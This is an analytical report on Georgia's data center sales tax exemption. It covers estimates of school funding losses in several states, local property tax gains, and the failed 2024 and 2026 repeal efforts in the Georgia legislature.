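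A host district can therefore gain much more than it loses, particularly if it has enough property wealth not to rely on equalization grants and its development authority abates little of the tax. Districts without data centers lose their share of the state money and get no new property to tax. Most of Georgia's 181 districts are probably in that position, because five counties around Atlanta have most of the state's data centers.

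## Estimates of school losses in other states

Good Jobs First has used sales tax records and forecasts to estimate school losses in three other states. It published estimates for Virginia in April 2026, Missouri in October and, with a partner, Ohio in November. Virginia and Missouri reserve part of their sales tax for schools, so an exempt purchase there costs schools a known amount. Georgia doesn't reserve any of its state sales tax for schools, and the $300 million estimate for Georgia depends on an assumption that the Virginia and Missouri estimates don't need.

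### Virginia reserves part of its sales tax

Virginia gave up more than $1 billion in sales tax from data centers in fiscal 2024, and about $267 million of that would have gone to schools, according to a Good Jobs First estimate that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The $1 billion figure probably comes from JLARC, Virginia's legislative review commission, because Virginia Business attributed the same figure to JLARC for that year, up from $685 million in fiscal 2023.

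*Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026), by the Commonwealth Institute, a think tank critical of the exemption, explains that Virginia dedicates part of its sales tax to K-12 schools. The basic tax is 5.3 cents on the dollar. Public schools get 1.375 cents of that, most of it divided among districts by the number of school-age children. If the exempted tax was $1.03 billion, the schools' share comes to $267 million, which matches the published estimate.

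Good Jobs First therefore seems to have counted only the reserved money and left out school funding from the general fund, which receives a larger share of the sales tax.

The loss to Virginia's schools has probably grown a lot since 2024. In the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), data center operators reported $21.7 billion of exempt purchases in fiscal 2024 and $33.2 billion in fiscal 2025. The part of the tax reserved for schools would have been $298 million in fiscal 2024 and $456 million in fiscal 2025. Nobody checked the operators' figures, but errors are unlikely to explain a 53% increase in one year.

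Reserving part of a tax for schools doesn't guarantee that they end up with more money. If that part brought in another $267 million, lawmakers could spend less on schools from the general fund, but they would have to decide to do so. In Georgia, by contrast, schools get nothing extra from the state unless lawmakers decide to give it to them.

### Ohio's loss and its school funding gap

Ohio has the best evidence of what its exemption costs because its tax department calculated the cost after the fact. The state lost $554.9 million in tax revenue in 2024 and $1.57 billion in 2025, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. The department had forecast $136 million for 2025. Local governments lost another $166.8 million in 2024.

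Policy Matters Ohio and Good Jobs First found that the exemption cost more in 2025 than it would have taken to close that year's gap in school funding. Ohio's Fair School Funding Plan was supposed to base state aid on the actual cost of educating each child, but legislators abandoned it after four years of a six-year phase-in. By the two groups' count, that left schools $1.4 billion short in fiscal 2025 and $1.35 billion short in fiscal 2026.

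The comparison is accurate, but closing the gap would have taken almost 90% of the recovered tax. The groups also give a more cautious figure of $374 million, based on schools' usual share of the budget. That amount is $262 per student and would have closed about 27% of the fiscal 2025 gap.

When Ohio's lawmakers voted to end the exemption in their last budget, they wanted the money to help pay for income tax cuts, CBS News reported. The governor vetoed the change. Leading Republicans in Georgia had the same idea in 2026. It may therefore be too optimistic to assume that schools in either state would get a proportional share of the money.

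Ohio would also find it harder than Georgia to recover the revenue. It signed agreements of up to 40 years with Amazon, Google and Meta, and the suspension of new deals doesn't affect those agreements. Georgia's data center exemption ends for everyone on December 31, 2031.

Greg Lawson of the Buckeye Institute, a conservative think tank in Columbus, opposes taxing business equipment. He argued in The Times Leader's *Data center sales tax incentives come under debate* (2026) that sales tax should apply only when a business sells its final good or service. A state that taxes a manufacturer's machines and then its products collects twice, and customers pay both times. If the same reasoning applies to servers, the exemption corrects a flaw in the tax, and schools have not lost money they should have received.

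Lawson's argument works best when the state taxes the final sale. If a data center's customers pay no sales tax on its services, or live in other states, exempting the servers means the state collects no sales tax at any stage. The argument is also about what a good tax would look like, so it doesn't change how much revenue the existing tax would have raised.

### Missouri's estimate is mostly about the future

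Missouri's state sales tax is 4.225%, and one percentage point of it goes to schools under a measure called Proposition C, so a $100 million exempt purchase costs schools $1 million, wherever in the state the data center is. In March 2026, the state's revenue department reviewed a proposed ballot measure to repeal the exemption and listed the school district trust fund among the funds that repeal would affect (Missouri State Auditor, 2026).

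Good Jobs First estimated that three projects could cost the state up to $9.9 billion in sales tax. Schools' part of that is 1 ÷ 4.225, or just under 24%, which gives the published loss of about $2.35 billion. STL.News' *Missouri Data Center Tax Breaks Risk $2.3B for Schools* (2026) lists the loss for each project, from which the purchases follow:

| Project | Period | Loss to schools | Exempt purchases this implies |
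|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Kansas City | 2024–2038 | $206 million | $21 billion |
| Nebius, Independence | 2026–2045 | $1.48 billion | $148 billion |
| Crusoe, Warrenton | 2027–2046 | $662 million | $66 billion |

About 91% of the estimated loss comes from Nebius and Crusoe, and almost all of that depends on equipment they have not bought yet. When Good Jobs First wrote the report, it could not confirm that the state would exempt this equipment. The Meta project had an approved exemption, but the estimate uses the maximum Meta may claim, so its share of the loss is also an upper limit.

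The Nebius figure is particularly hard to accept without more evidence. Purchases of $148 billion over 20 years would average $7.4 billion a year, but KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks* (2026) described the whole project as a $6 billion data center. That price may leave out many of the servers, and Missouri's exemption also covers electricity and water, but the company would still have to spend more than the announced price in an average year.

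The estimate may also cover too many years. Missouri Partnership's *Data Centers in Missouri* (2025), a brochure for companies considering the state, says that the exemptions last up to 15 years for a new data center. Removing the last five years from the Nebius and Crusoe estimates would lower the total to about $1.8 billion, if spending were even from year to year. But developers can combine the exemption with local incentives, which might cover those five years.

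However, the estimate covers only three projects. The Missouri Budget Project (2026), a separate organization, counted roughly 50 data centers in the state and about 16 proposals for more.

Losses so far have been much smaller. Hoodline's *St. Louis taxpayers shell out $77M* (2026), which summarizes St. Louis Post-Dispatch reporting, puts the tax breaks at about $77 million. If all of that were state sales tax, the schools' share would be about $18 million.

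The three projects would cost schools about $121 million a year if each project's cost is spread evenly over its period. KCUR reported that Missouri would need another $270 million in 2028 to fund its school formula fully, so the projected loss is significant. But it is still a projection, not a record of money schools have already lost. Georgia's cost estimate is much more reliable than Missouri's because it covers a single year and draws on applications from 34 data centers.

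### St. Louis districts report their losses

Good Jobs First has also estimated that St. Louis-area school districts lost about $380 million over eight years. This estimate differs in that it covers property tax lost to incentives for all kinds of development, not data centers in particular.

Most of the loss came from tax increment financing, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Watchdog report finds SLPS loses $2,360 per student annually from tax incentives* (2025). Under this arrangement, schools and other public services continue to receive the amount of property tax a site generated before a developer built there, and the increase helps pay for the development. The arrangement can last for decades.

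The evidence that schools lost this money is unusually direct. An earlier edition of the study, Good Jobs First's *Overarching Disparities* (2024), took most of its figures from the districts' own annual financial reports, where Statement No. 77 requires them to disclose abatement losses. It found that 24 districts lost at least $260.7 million between 2017 and 2022.

News reports differ on how many districts the newer study covers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution gave 24, while St. Louis Public Radio gave 28 in one place and 24 in another. The St. Louis city district lost by far the most, almost $240 million. The suburban Rockwood district, which has more students, lost $4.7 million.

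Otis Williams, who leads the city's development agency, rejected the findings, arguing that many of the properties were vacant and paid little or no tax, so the incentives gave schools a chance of more revenue later. But he did not know how many had been vacant. If most were in use, or would have attracted a developer anyway, his argument fails. The accounts show how much tax the incentives removed, but without that information they cannot show how much the districts would have collected otherwise.

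### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Period | Loss to schools | Tax covered | Link to schools | But-for share considered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | FY 2027 | $300 million | Apparently state sales tax | Assumed share of the state budget | Mentioned, but apparently not applied |
| Virginia | FY 2024 | $267 million | Sales tax | Part reserved for schools | Apparently not |
| Ohio | 2025 | $374 million | State sales tax | Assumed share of the state budget | No |
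| Missouri | 2024–2046 | $2.35 billion | State sales tax | Part reserved for schools | Apparently not |
| St. Louis area | Eight years | $380 million | Property tax | Losses in districts' accounts | No |

Good Jobs First produced every estimate in the table, alone or with Policy Matters Ohio, so the results can't independently confirm one another. All four sales tax estimates probably count tax on data centers that would not have come without an exemption, which may be a mistake. Some of the inputs are independent, however. Ohio's cost figure comes from its tax department, Virginia's apparently from JLARC, and Georgia's apparently from the University of Georgia.

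Schools' share of the exempted tax is about a quarter in Virginia, Ohio and Missouri, compared with 39% in Georgia. Georgia's share depends on how lawmakers would have spent the money. Applying Ohio's share to Georgia's forecast would reduce the estimated school loss from $300 million to about $182 million. That may be too low, because Ohio's figure covers only district-run schools and because the split of school costs between state and districts varies by state.

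Georgia's closest equivalent to the reserved taxes in Virginia and Missouri is the E-SPLOST. If Good Jobs First had counted only reserved taxes in Georgia, its estimate would have been at most $190 million, and the link to schools would have been much stronger. The loss would also have fallen only on districts with data centers. Virginia and Missouri collect their school taxes statewide, so a district far from any data center shares the loss.

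All of the estimates include tax on data centers that the exemption attracted. Ross Milton, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin data center tax break to cost state more than $2 billion* (2026) that the projected loss was "not really revenue that the state realistically could have ever captured", because the companies probably wouldn't have come to Wisconsin without incentives. If he is right, Wisconsin's schools have lost little or nothing.

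Wisconsin is newer to the data center business than Georgia or Virginia, where companies have other reasons to build. In Virginia, JLARC used to attribute 90% to 100% of data center activity to the tax exemption. In November 2026, according to Heckt's *JLARC*, it lowered that estimate to about 50% after a statistical analysis of exemptions across the country. At 50%, the loss to Virginia's schools falls from $267 million to about $134 million.

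A study defending Ohio's exemption argued that ending it would reduce investment by 35%, WYSU (2025) reported. If so, about two-thirds of the investment would still happen without the exemption, and the loss to Ohio's schools would be about $243 million instead of $374 million.

These shares are closer to the University of Georgia's 30% than to the 90% that its researchers once took from Virginia. They also suggest that the 30% is uncertain, since JLARC and the Georgia researchers both compared states statistically but got quite different results. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the two states' markets.

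Neither share is high enough for the state treasury to break even. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports JLARC's finding that Virginia's exemption saved companies an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025 and brought in $179.4 million in state tax, or 22 cents per dollar. JLARC counted all of the exempted tax as a cost. If a 50% share is applied to both the cost and the revenue, the net loss falls from $632 million a year to $226 million. Virginia would need a share of about 69% to break even, compared with 77% in Georgia.

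### Loudoun County taxes the servers

Those results leave out local property tax, which can be worth more than all the new state revenue. Loudoun County in northern Virginia taxes the servers inside data centers as well as the land and buildings. The Commonwealth Institute reported that the county expects nearly $1.3 billion, or 40% of its general fund, from taxes on data center equipment and other personal property in the year to June 2027. In The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*, the county's head of economic development said residents understood that data centers were why the county was "building schools and keeping taxes low".

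Anthony Elmo of Good Jobs First praised Loudoun for this, telling The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the county had "basically offset" the sales tax exemption. That is true for Loudoun, but the county's revenue does not help a school district in southwest Virginia that loses part of its reserved sales tax.

The Virginia Department of Taxation's report shows that estimated tax revenue from data centers exceeds the exempted sales tax only when local taxes are included. Virginia exempted $3.23 billion in sales tax over fiscal 2024 and 2025. A model by the state's economic development agency estimated that data center activity in those two years would bring in $1.72 billion in state tax and $3.63 billion in local tax, counting five years of revenue for each year's activity.

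| Share of activity due to the exemption | Sales tax lost | State and local tax gained | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in Georgia | $2.26 billion | $1.60 billion | −$0.66 billion |
| 50%, JLARC's new assumption | $1.62 billion | $2.67 billion | +$1.06 billion |
| 90%, the department's assumption | $0.32 billion | $4.81 billion | +$4.49 billion |

At 50%, Virginia's state and local governments together gain more than they lose, but about two-thirds of the new revenue goes to local governments. The model leaves out local incentives and relies on what companies reported, so the true result is probably less favorable. Still, it supports the argument that an exemption can lose money for the state but make money for state and local governments combined. The school estimates don't account for this point in the exemption's favor.

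Georgia's counties can tax servers too. To get results like Loudoun's, they would have to assess that equipment properly and give fewer abatements. They would also need far more servers, since few places will ever have as many data centers as Loudoun.

### What districts actually receive

Forecasts of property tax revenue deserve as much suspicion as forecasts of losses. In Missouri, Callaway County approved a tax break for another Crusoe project in December 2026. A lawyer for the county said its analysis showed public schools would receive just under $500 million over 25 years, according to KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026). At the same meeting, a Crusoe representative said the agreement would total almost $100 million. The two figures may cover different taxes.

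The superintendent of the North Callaway district, which has about 1,000 students, supported the project on the condition that the county abate taxes on equipment but not on real estate. The demand was sensible, but equipment usually makes up most of a data center's value.

The Smithville School District, also in Missouri, expected more than $1 million a year from Meta's data center in Kansas City but received $86,839 in 2024, according to the Show-Me Institute's *Kansas City's Data Center Boom*. Construction delays and problems with city permits had held up the revenue.

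The school district in DeKalb, Illinois, has done much better. It collected $2.3 million from a Meta data center in 2023 and $18.8 million in 2026, more than 20% of its property tax revenue that year. It received this money despite a 20-year abatement that cuts Meta's property tax by more than half. The superintendent said in Northern Public Radio's *How data center projects impact Illinois schools* (2026) that the money had helped the district open a new school sooner.

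Meta also has exemptions from Illinois sales tax and from a state tax that helps fund schools. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First said that some districts gain from the data center while "everybody else is losing taxes".

### When the state takes the revenue

Local officials in Abilene, Texas, gave OpenAI's $3.5 billion Stargate data center project an 85% cut in local property taxes for ten years. The project still raised the school district's revenue substantially, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, but most of the increase goes to the state under the Texas school funding formula. Carrie Collier-Brown, an energy lawyer in Texas, called the added revenue a "huge windfall" that the district could not keep.

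Texas uses such a formula to stop districts with valuable property from having far more to spend than others. Schools as a whole gain only if the state gives the money to poorer districts instead of spending it on something else. In that case Texas students still benefit, though not especially those in Abilene.

Georgia's formula usually offsets a smaller part of a district's gain, but poorer districts could lose all of it through smaller equalization grants. Abilene is a better guide than Loudoun to what those districts will gain from a data center.

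West Virginia law sends 70% of additional property tax from data centers to a special state fund and leaves 30% in the county. Kelly Allen, who directs the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy, said it was unclear whether school districts would get any of it. Her group calculates that the state and its local schools lose $1 billion for every $20 billion of data center development.

If Georgia split the money the way West Virginia does, the amount its schools could collect from a typical complex would fall from $13.6 million a year to about $4.1 million, even if they kept their usual share of what stayed in the county.

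## Attempts to end or limit the exemption

Georgia lawmakers have tried twice to collect more sales tax from data centers, in 2024 and 2026. Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the 2024 bill, and the state House never voted on the main 2026 bill. The leading sponsors in 2026 wanted to use the money for tax cuts, so even a successful repeal would probably have brought schools much less than Good Jobs First's estimate.

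### From the 2018 law to the 2024 veto

The exemption began as House Bill 696, and few lawmakers objected to it. The data center developer Switch lobbied so hard for the bill that people called it the "Switch bill", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). Switch built a large campus west of Atlanta right after it passed. That suggests the tax break attracted the company, but Switch would also have had reason to lobby for it if it already wanted to build in Georgia.

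A Georgia Senate committee's version of *HB 696* (2018) already included a reporting requirement and an automatic repeal. In 2022, when nobody had good figures for the cost, the Georgia General Assembly passed House Bill 1291, which extended both the data center exemption and the older computer equipment exemption and lowered the job and investment thresholds for smaller counties.

The state still expected to forgo only $44 million in 2024 and get $13 million back from other sales taxes. Lawmakers nevertheless passed House Bill 1192, which would have paused the exemption for two years from July 1 and set up a committee to study how data centers affect the power grid. ABC News reported that it was the only bill to advance after a months-long review of Georgia's business tax breaks.

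Kemp vetoed the freeze after intensive lobbying. He wrote that companies had already planned data centers around the exemption, and that an "abrupt" freeze would undermine investments they had made "in reliance on the recent extension". He also said it would hold back infrastructure and jobs. Lawmakers had passed that extension in 2022 without reliable cost figures.

The University of Georgia later estimated that the state gave up $450.6 million in tax revenue in 2024, ten times the forecast lawmakers had. A better forecast might not have changed Kemp's decision, since his stated reasons were about companies' plans, not the cost.

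### What the 2026 bills would have ended

Early in the 2026 session, lawmakers had much stronger evidence against the exemption. The university had found that 70% of data center construction would have happened anyway, and the state had raised its forecast for the two exemptions to $2.5 billion. Alston & Bird compared the main bills in February, and the Metro Atlanta Chamber's *2026 Sine Die Report* (2026) recorded what happened to most of them.

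| Bill | What it would have ended | From | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 408 | The data center exemption, for everyone | January 1, 2027 | No Senate vote |
| HB 559 | The data center exemption, for everyone | December 31, 2026 | Did not pass |
| SB 436 | New data center certificates, for one year | July 1, 2026 | Did not pass |
| SB 410, as introduced | New data center certificates | When signed | Senate amended it |
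| SB 410, as amended | New certificates under both exemptions | When signed | Passed the Senate only |
| SB 476 | The data center exemption and other tax breaks | 2027 | Passed the Senate only |

House Bill 1012 would have paused data center construction until March 1, 2027. Democrats introduced it, and it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled legislature.

SB 410 went further than any other bill that dealt mainly with data centers. Its sponsor, Matt Brass, the Republican chair of the Senate Rules Committee, voted for the exemption in 2018. He told Bloomberg Government that local opposition to Project Sail, a proposed $17 billion data center campus near his home, "probably flipped me 100% on the issue."

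All 17 sponsors of SB 410 were Republicans, according to *GA SB410* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker BillTrack50. SB 408 had 16 Democratic sponsors and six Republican ones (BillTrack50, 2026). Three senators sponsored both, so 36 of Georgia's 56 senators sponsored at least one bill against the exemption.

The Senate passed SB 410 on March 6 by 32 votes to 21, a closer result than that support would suggest. The 21 votes against it don't measure support for the tax break, because the bill also contained rules for power contracts with large customers. Democrats argued that these rules did too little to protect households from the cost of new power plants. Senate Democratic leader Harold Jones, a sponsor of SB 408, complained that SB 410 amounted to telling data centers "we'll trust you", according to Georgia Recorder's *Georgia lawmakers move to wind down perks for data centers* (2026).

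### Companies that already had certificates

How soon schools would see any money depended on when companies that already had certificates would lose their exemption. SB 408 would have ended it at the start of 2027. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 410* (2026) would have left certificates issued before it took effect valid on their old terms, which run to the end of 2031 for data centers.

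The table shows the difference this makes, using the state's estimates from Griffin and Dunn (2026), *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408*, and Griffin and Dunn (2026), *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410*, which covers the bill as introduced. The lower figure in each range applies if 30% of the newly taxed purchases disappear. The E-SPLOST columns are calculated from the estimated local tax and show what the one-cent school tax would raise if every data center were in a district that collects it.

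| Fiscal year | SB 408, state tax | SB 408, E-SPLOST | SB 410 as introduced, state tax | SB 410 as introduced, E-SPLOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $47–67 million | $12–17 million | $55–78 million | $14–19 million |
| 2029 | $346–495 million | $87–124 million | $225–322 million | $56–80 million |
| 2031 | $613–875 million | $153–219 million | $391–559 million | $98–140 million |

Both bills would have raised little at first because the older exemption would have kept most data center equipment tax-free until the end of 2028. Assuming schools received 39.4% of the state tax from SB 410, they would have gotten between $21 million and $31 million in fiscal 2027, at most about a tenth of the $300 million estimate.

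The Senate largely fixed this by adding the older exemption to SB 410. By Griffin and Dunn's method, the amended bill would have raised up to $498 million in state tax in fiscal 2028, compared with $88 million for the original. It would also have raised up to $124 million in E-SPLOST revenue that year, instead of $22 million.

These figures depend on how the state would have treated certificates under the older exemption. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Legislature takes aim at data center tax breaks on Crossover Day* (2026) reported that the bill honored current exemptions through 2028 and 2031. But companies must apply for the older exemption each calendar year, so without new certificates they would apparently have lost it at the end of 2026.

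The estimates for SB 410 could also be too high because they count only replacement equipment as still exempt. A certified owner with unfinished buildings could have filled them with new servers tax-free. Owners of announced projects would also have had a strong reason to apply for a certificate before the law took effect. However, new tenants would have had to pay the tax even in a building whose owner had a certificate.

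### Tax cuts would have used much of the money

On February 12 the Senate voted 32 to 18 for SB 476, which would have made the first $50,000 of a single person's income and the first $100,000 of a married couple's free of state income tax. Ending the data center exemption would have paid for part of the tax cut, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Senate Votes to Slash Income Tax, End Data Center Breaks* (2026). Schools would have received E-SPLOST revenue but little or none of the additional state tax revenue.

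House leaders wanted property tax relief instead. An early version of their bill, the Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 1116* (2026), would have extended the data center exemption to the end of 2037. But from 2028 it would have charged certified data centers, including existing certificate holders, a new excise tax equal to the sales tax they avoided. Based on the university's forecast, the tax could have raised about $1.5 billion in 2028 if it replaced both state and local sales tax.

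That money would have gone into a fund that gave counties, cities and school systems grants for homeowner tax relief. Districts would have received some of it, but mainly to replace property tax they could no longer collect. The excise tax also seems to have included the one cent that would normally go to local school construction, so a district with several data centers could have lost its direct claim to that money.

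This version needed a constitutional amendment, which failed in the House in early March. House Republicans then passed a narrower bill, 98 to 68 (Tagami, 2026, *Georgia House Republicans Send Pared Back Property Tax Cut to Senate*). The bill would have limited yearly property tax increases to the higher of 3% or inflation.

A House Rules Committee version of the Georgia General Assembly's *HB 1116* stated an intention to use sales tax revenue from computer equipment for homeowner relief grants from 2029, after the older exemption expires. School systems could have received these grants too. But this version did not end the data center exemption, so certified data centers could have avoided the tax until 2032. Later legislatures could also have ignored that intention.

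Another proposal in the Georgia General Assembly would have put data center sales tax into a "Georgia Property Tax Fairness Fund" for resident tax relief. None of these plans would have added the recovered state tax directly to school budgets. If lawmakers restored the ordinary sales tax, only the E-SPLOST part would go to schools automatically.

### How the repeal failed

SB 410 reached the House on March 6 but did not advance past a second reading four days later. The Senate Finance Committee also added a repeal of the data center exemption to the Georgia General Assembly's *HB 186* (2026), but no repeal became law. The House's property tax bill failed in the Senate.

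The two chambers did agree on a smaller income tax cut, House Bill 463, which lowers the rate from 5.19% to 4.99% in 2026 and then gradually to 3.99%. To help pay for it, lawmakers ended tax breaks for remote work, electric vehicle chargers and port traffic, among others, according to JD Supra's *Georgia Legislature concludes 2026 session* (2026). The House declined to add the data center exemption to the list, so the repeal failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push* (2026).

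The dispute over how to spend the money probably contributed. Brass was still negotiating with Kemp's office in the last week of the session, so the risk of a second veto probably contributed too. Brass said afterward that it "would've been nice to get it done" but that lawmakers had still cut taxes.

HB 463 may make it harder for schools to benefit from a later repeal of the exemption. It delays each further income tax cut by a year if the state's revenue projections don't grow by at least 3%. Sales tax from data centers would raise those projections, so a repeal could help trigger tax cuts that are already law, leaving less of the recovered money for schools.

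### The arguments over repeal

The industry mainly argues that Georgia should keep its promises. In *Georgia risks competitive advantage with bills that curb data center growth* (Levi, 2026), the president of the Data Center Coalition argued that changing the rules after companies commit billions of dollars would worry investors in every industry. Kenny Mullins, who leads a group of construction unions in north Georgia, told Bloomberg Government that ending the exemption early would also break a promise to workers, and that many would have to look for new jobs.

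This argument is strong against SB 408, which would have taxed owners who had already built on the expectation of an exemption through 2031. It is weaker against SB 410, which protected those owners. A company that had bought land without yet obtaining a certificate could still complain, but the state had not approved its exemption.

The coalition also points to the taxes data centers pay. Levi put these at $1.06 billion for the state and $767 million for local governments in 2023, and credited data centers with 176,000 jobs. These totals cover the whole industry, including data centers that would have come without the exemption.

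Even so, the amount of state tax the industry pays matters as much to the dispute as the number of companies that would have come anyway. The University of Georgia's results imply only about $138.5 million in new state tax from all data center activity in 2025. If the true figure were $1.06 billion and 30% of the activity depended on the exemption, the exemption would have brought in about $318 million, a little less than the roughly $332 million in tax that the state gave up that year on data centers that would have come anyway.

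Levi's figures and the university's may not measure the same thing. Levi counted about 30,000 direct jobs in 2023, many of them in construction, while the university estimated that 1,873 people worked in Georgia's data centers in 2025. The coalition's definition of the industry is evidently much broader, and Levi did not show how much of the tax comes from data centers that use the exemption.

Supporters of repeal argue that the companies don't need the exemption. According to the Statesboro Herald's *Resistance to data centers fuels flood of Georgia bills targeting the industry*, Brass said the companies come for Georgia's energy rates, business climate, weather and property values, and that he did not believe the tax incentive was a reason. The university, however, attributes almost a third of the activity to the exemption.

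Project Sail's developer, Prologis, said it chose its site mainly because power lines were already nearby. This supports Brass's view, although it better explains why Prologis chose that site within Georgia than why it chose Georgia over another state.

Mark Woodall of the Sierra Club called it "disgraceful" that the tax breaks go to the richest companies in history, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers leave data center tax breaks intact, punt on energy costs* (2026). The companies' wealth makes the exemption harder to defend politically, but it doesn't show whether they would build in Georgia without it.

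### Public opinion and the new governor

Public anger about data centers is better documented than public opinion on the exemption. Chuck Hufstetler, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, said that 80% of Georgians supported his bill to protect households from data centers' power costs, according to Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Senate votes to claw back data center tax breaks* (2026) reported that he told the Senate in March that the figure was 90%. Neither article identifies a poll, its sample or its question. Support for protection from higher power bills also may not reflect a view on the sales tax exemption.

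Elections are firmer evidence of discontent, though still not about the exemption alone. In 2025, two Democrats unseated Republicans on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities, after campaigns in which power bills were a major issue. In 2026, data centers were a top issue in the governor's race.

Keisha Lance Bottoms won that race on November 3, 2026, and will be the first Democrat to govern Georgia in more than 20 years. She supports a moratorium on new data centers, according to NPR's *Georgia elects the nation's first Black female governor* (2026). In an interview described in *Where they stand* (Bunch, 2026), she called a moratorium an "opportunity to reassess" the industry's effects. She has said less about the exemption, though she has put the tax breaks "on the table" as a possible source of money for Medicaid.

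A moratorium would affect schools differently from a repeal. It would limit future sales tax losses by reducing the number of new data centers, but schools would also lose the property tax those centers would have paid. Existing centers could keep replacing their servers tax-free.

Bottoms is less likely than Kemp to veto a repeal, but the legislature still has to pass one. NPR expected Republicans to keep at least one chamber. They could still support a repeal, since Republicans wrote SB 410, but a Republican majority that wants tax cuts and a governor who wants to expand Medicaid could easily disagree again about what to do with the money.

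SB 410 expired with the two-year legislative session, so its supporters need a new bill in 2027. No such bill seems to have attracted news coverage by early December. In late November, Tagami reported that a state analysis had found that the older exemption costs twice as much as it returns and could lose Georgia $1.5 billion by 2035. That projection presumably assumes that lawmakers will extend the exemption past 2028, as they did in 2022.

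The new figure also casts doubt on the state's $2.5 billion forecast. For that forecast to be right, the older exemption would apparently have to cost about $1.3 billion a year in state and local tax. A loss of $1.5 billion over several years is far less per year, even allowing for local tax and the revenue that comes back.

Lawmakers can end the older exemption by letting it expire, but schools would gain little from data center purchases unless lawmakers also ended or limited the 2018 exemption.

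### Company promises and other states' decisions

In the weeks before the midterm elections, technology giants were promising communities that they would seek fewer subsidies, be less secretive or provide more money, according to the Associated Press' *Facing Pushback on Data Centers, Tech Giants are Promising Hosts More Money* (2026). Microsoft's promise, the clearest example in Georgia, covers local tax breaks but not the state exemption.

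Bloomberg Government found that more than a dozen states were limiting or rewriting their exemptions by March 2026. Washington's legislature sent its governor a bill to scale back the state's exemption, and Michigan's legislature was considering repealing an exemption it had created in 2024.

Virginia's lawmakers held a special session over an exemption worth about $2 billion a year, then kept it, according to an opinion article by the voting rights advocate Tamieka Atkins in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker moved to pause incentives for new data centers while the state studies their effect on energy costs. Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium on construction but signed a law excluding new data centers from certain tax breaks. Georgia's next governor, by contrast, has campaigned for a temporary halt to construction and has not committed to ending the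 state's exemption.
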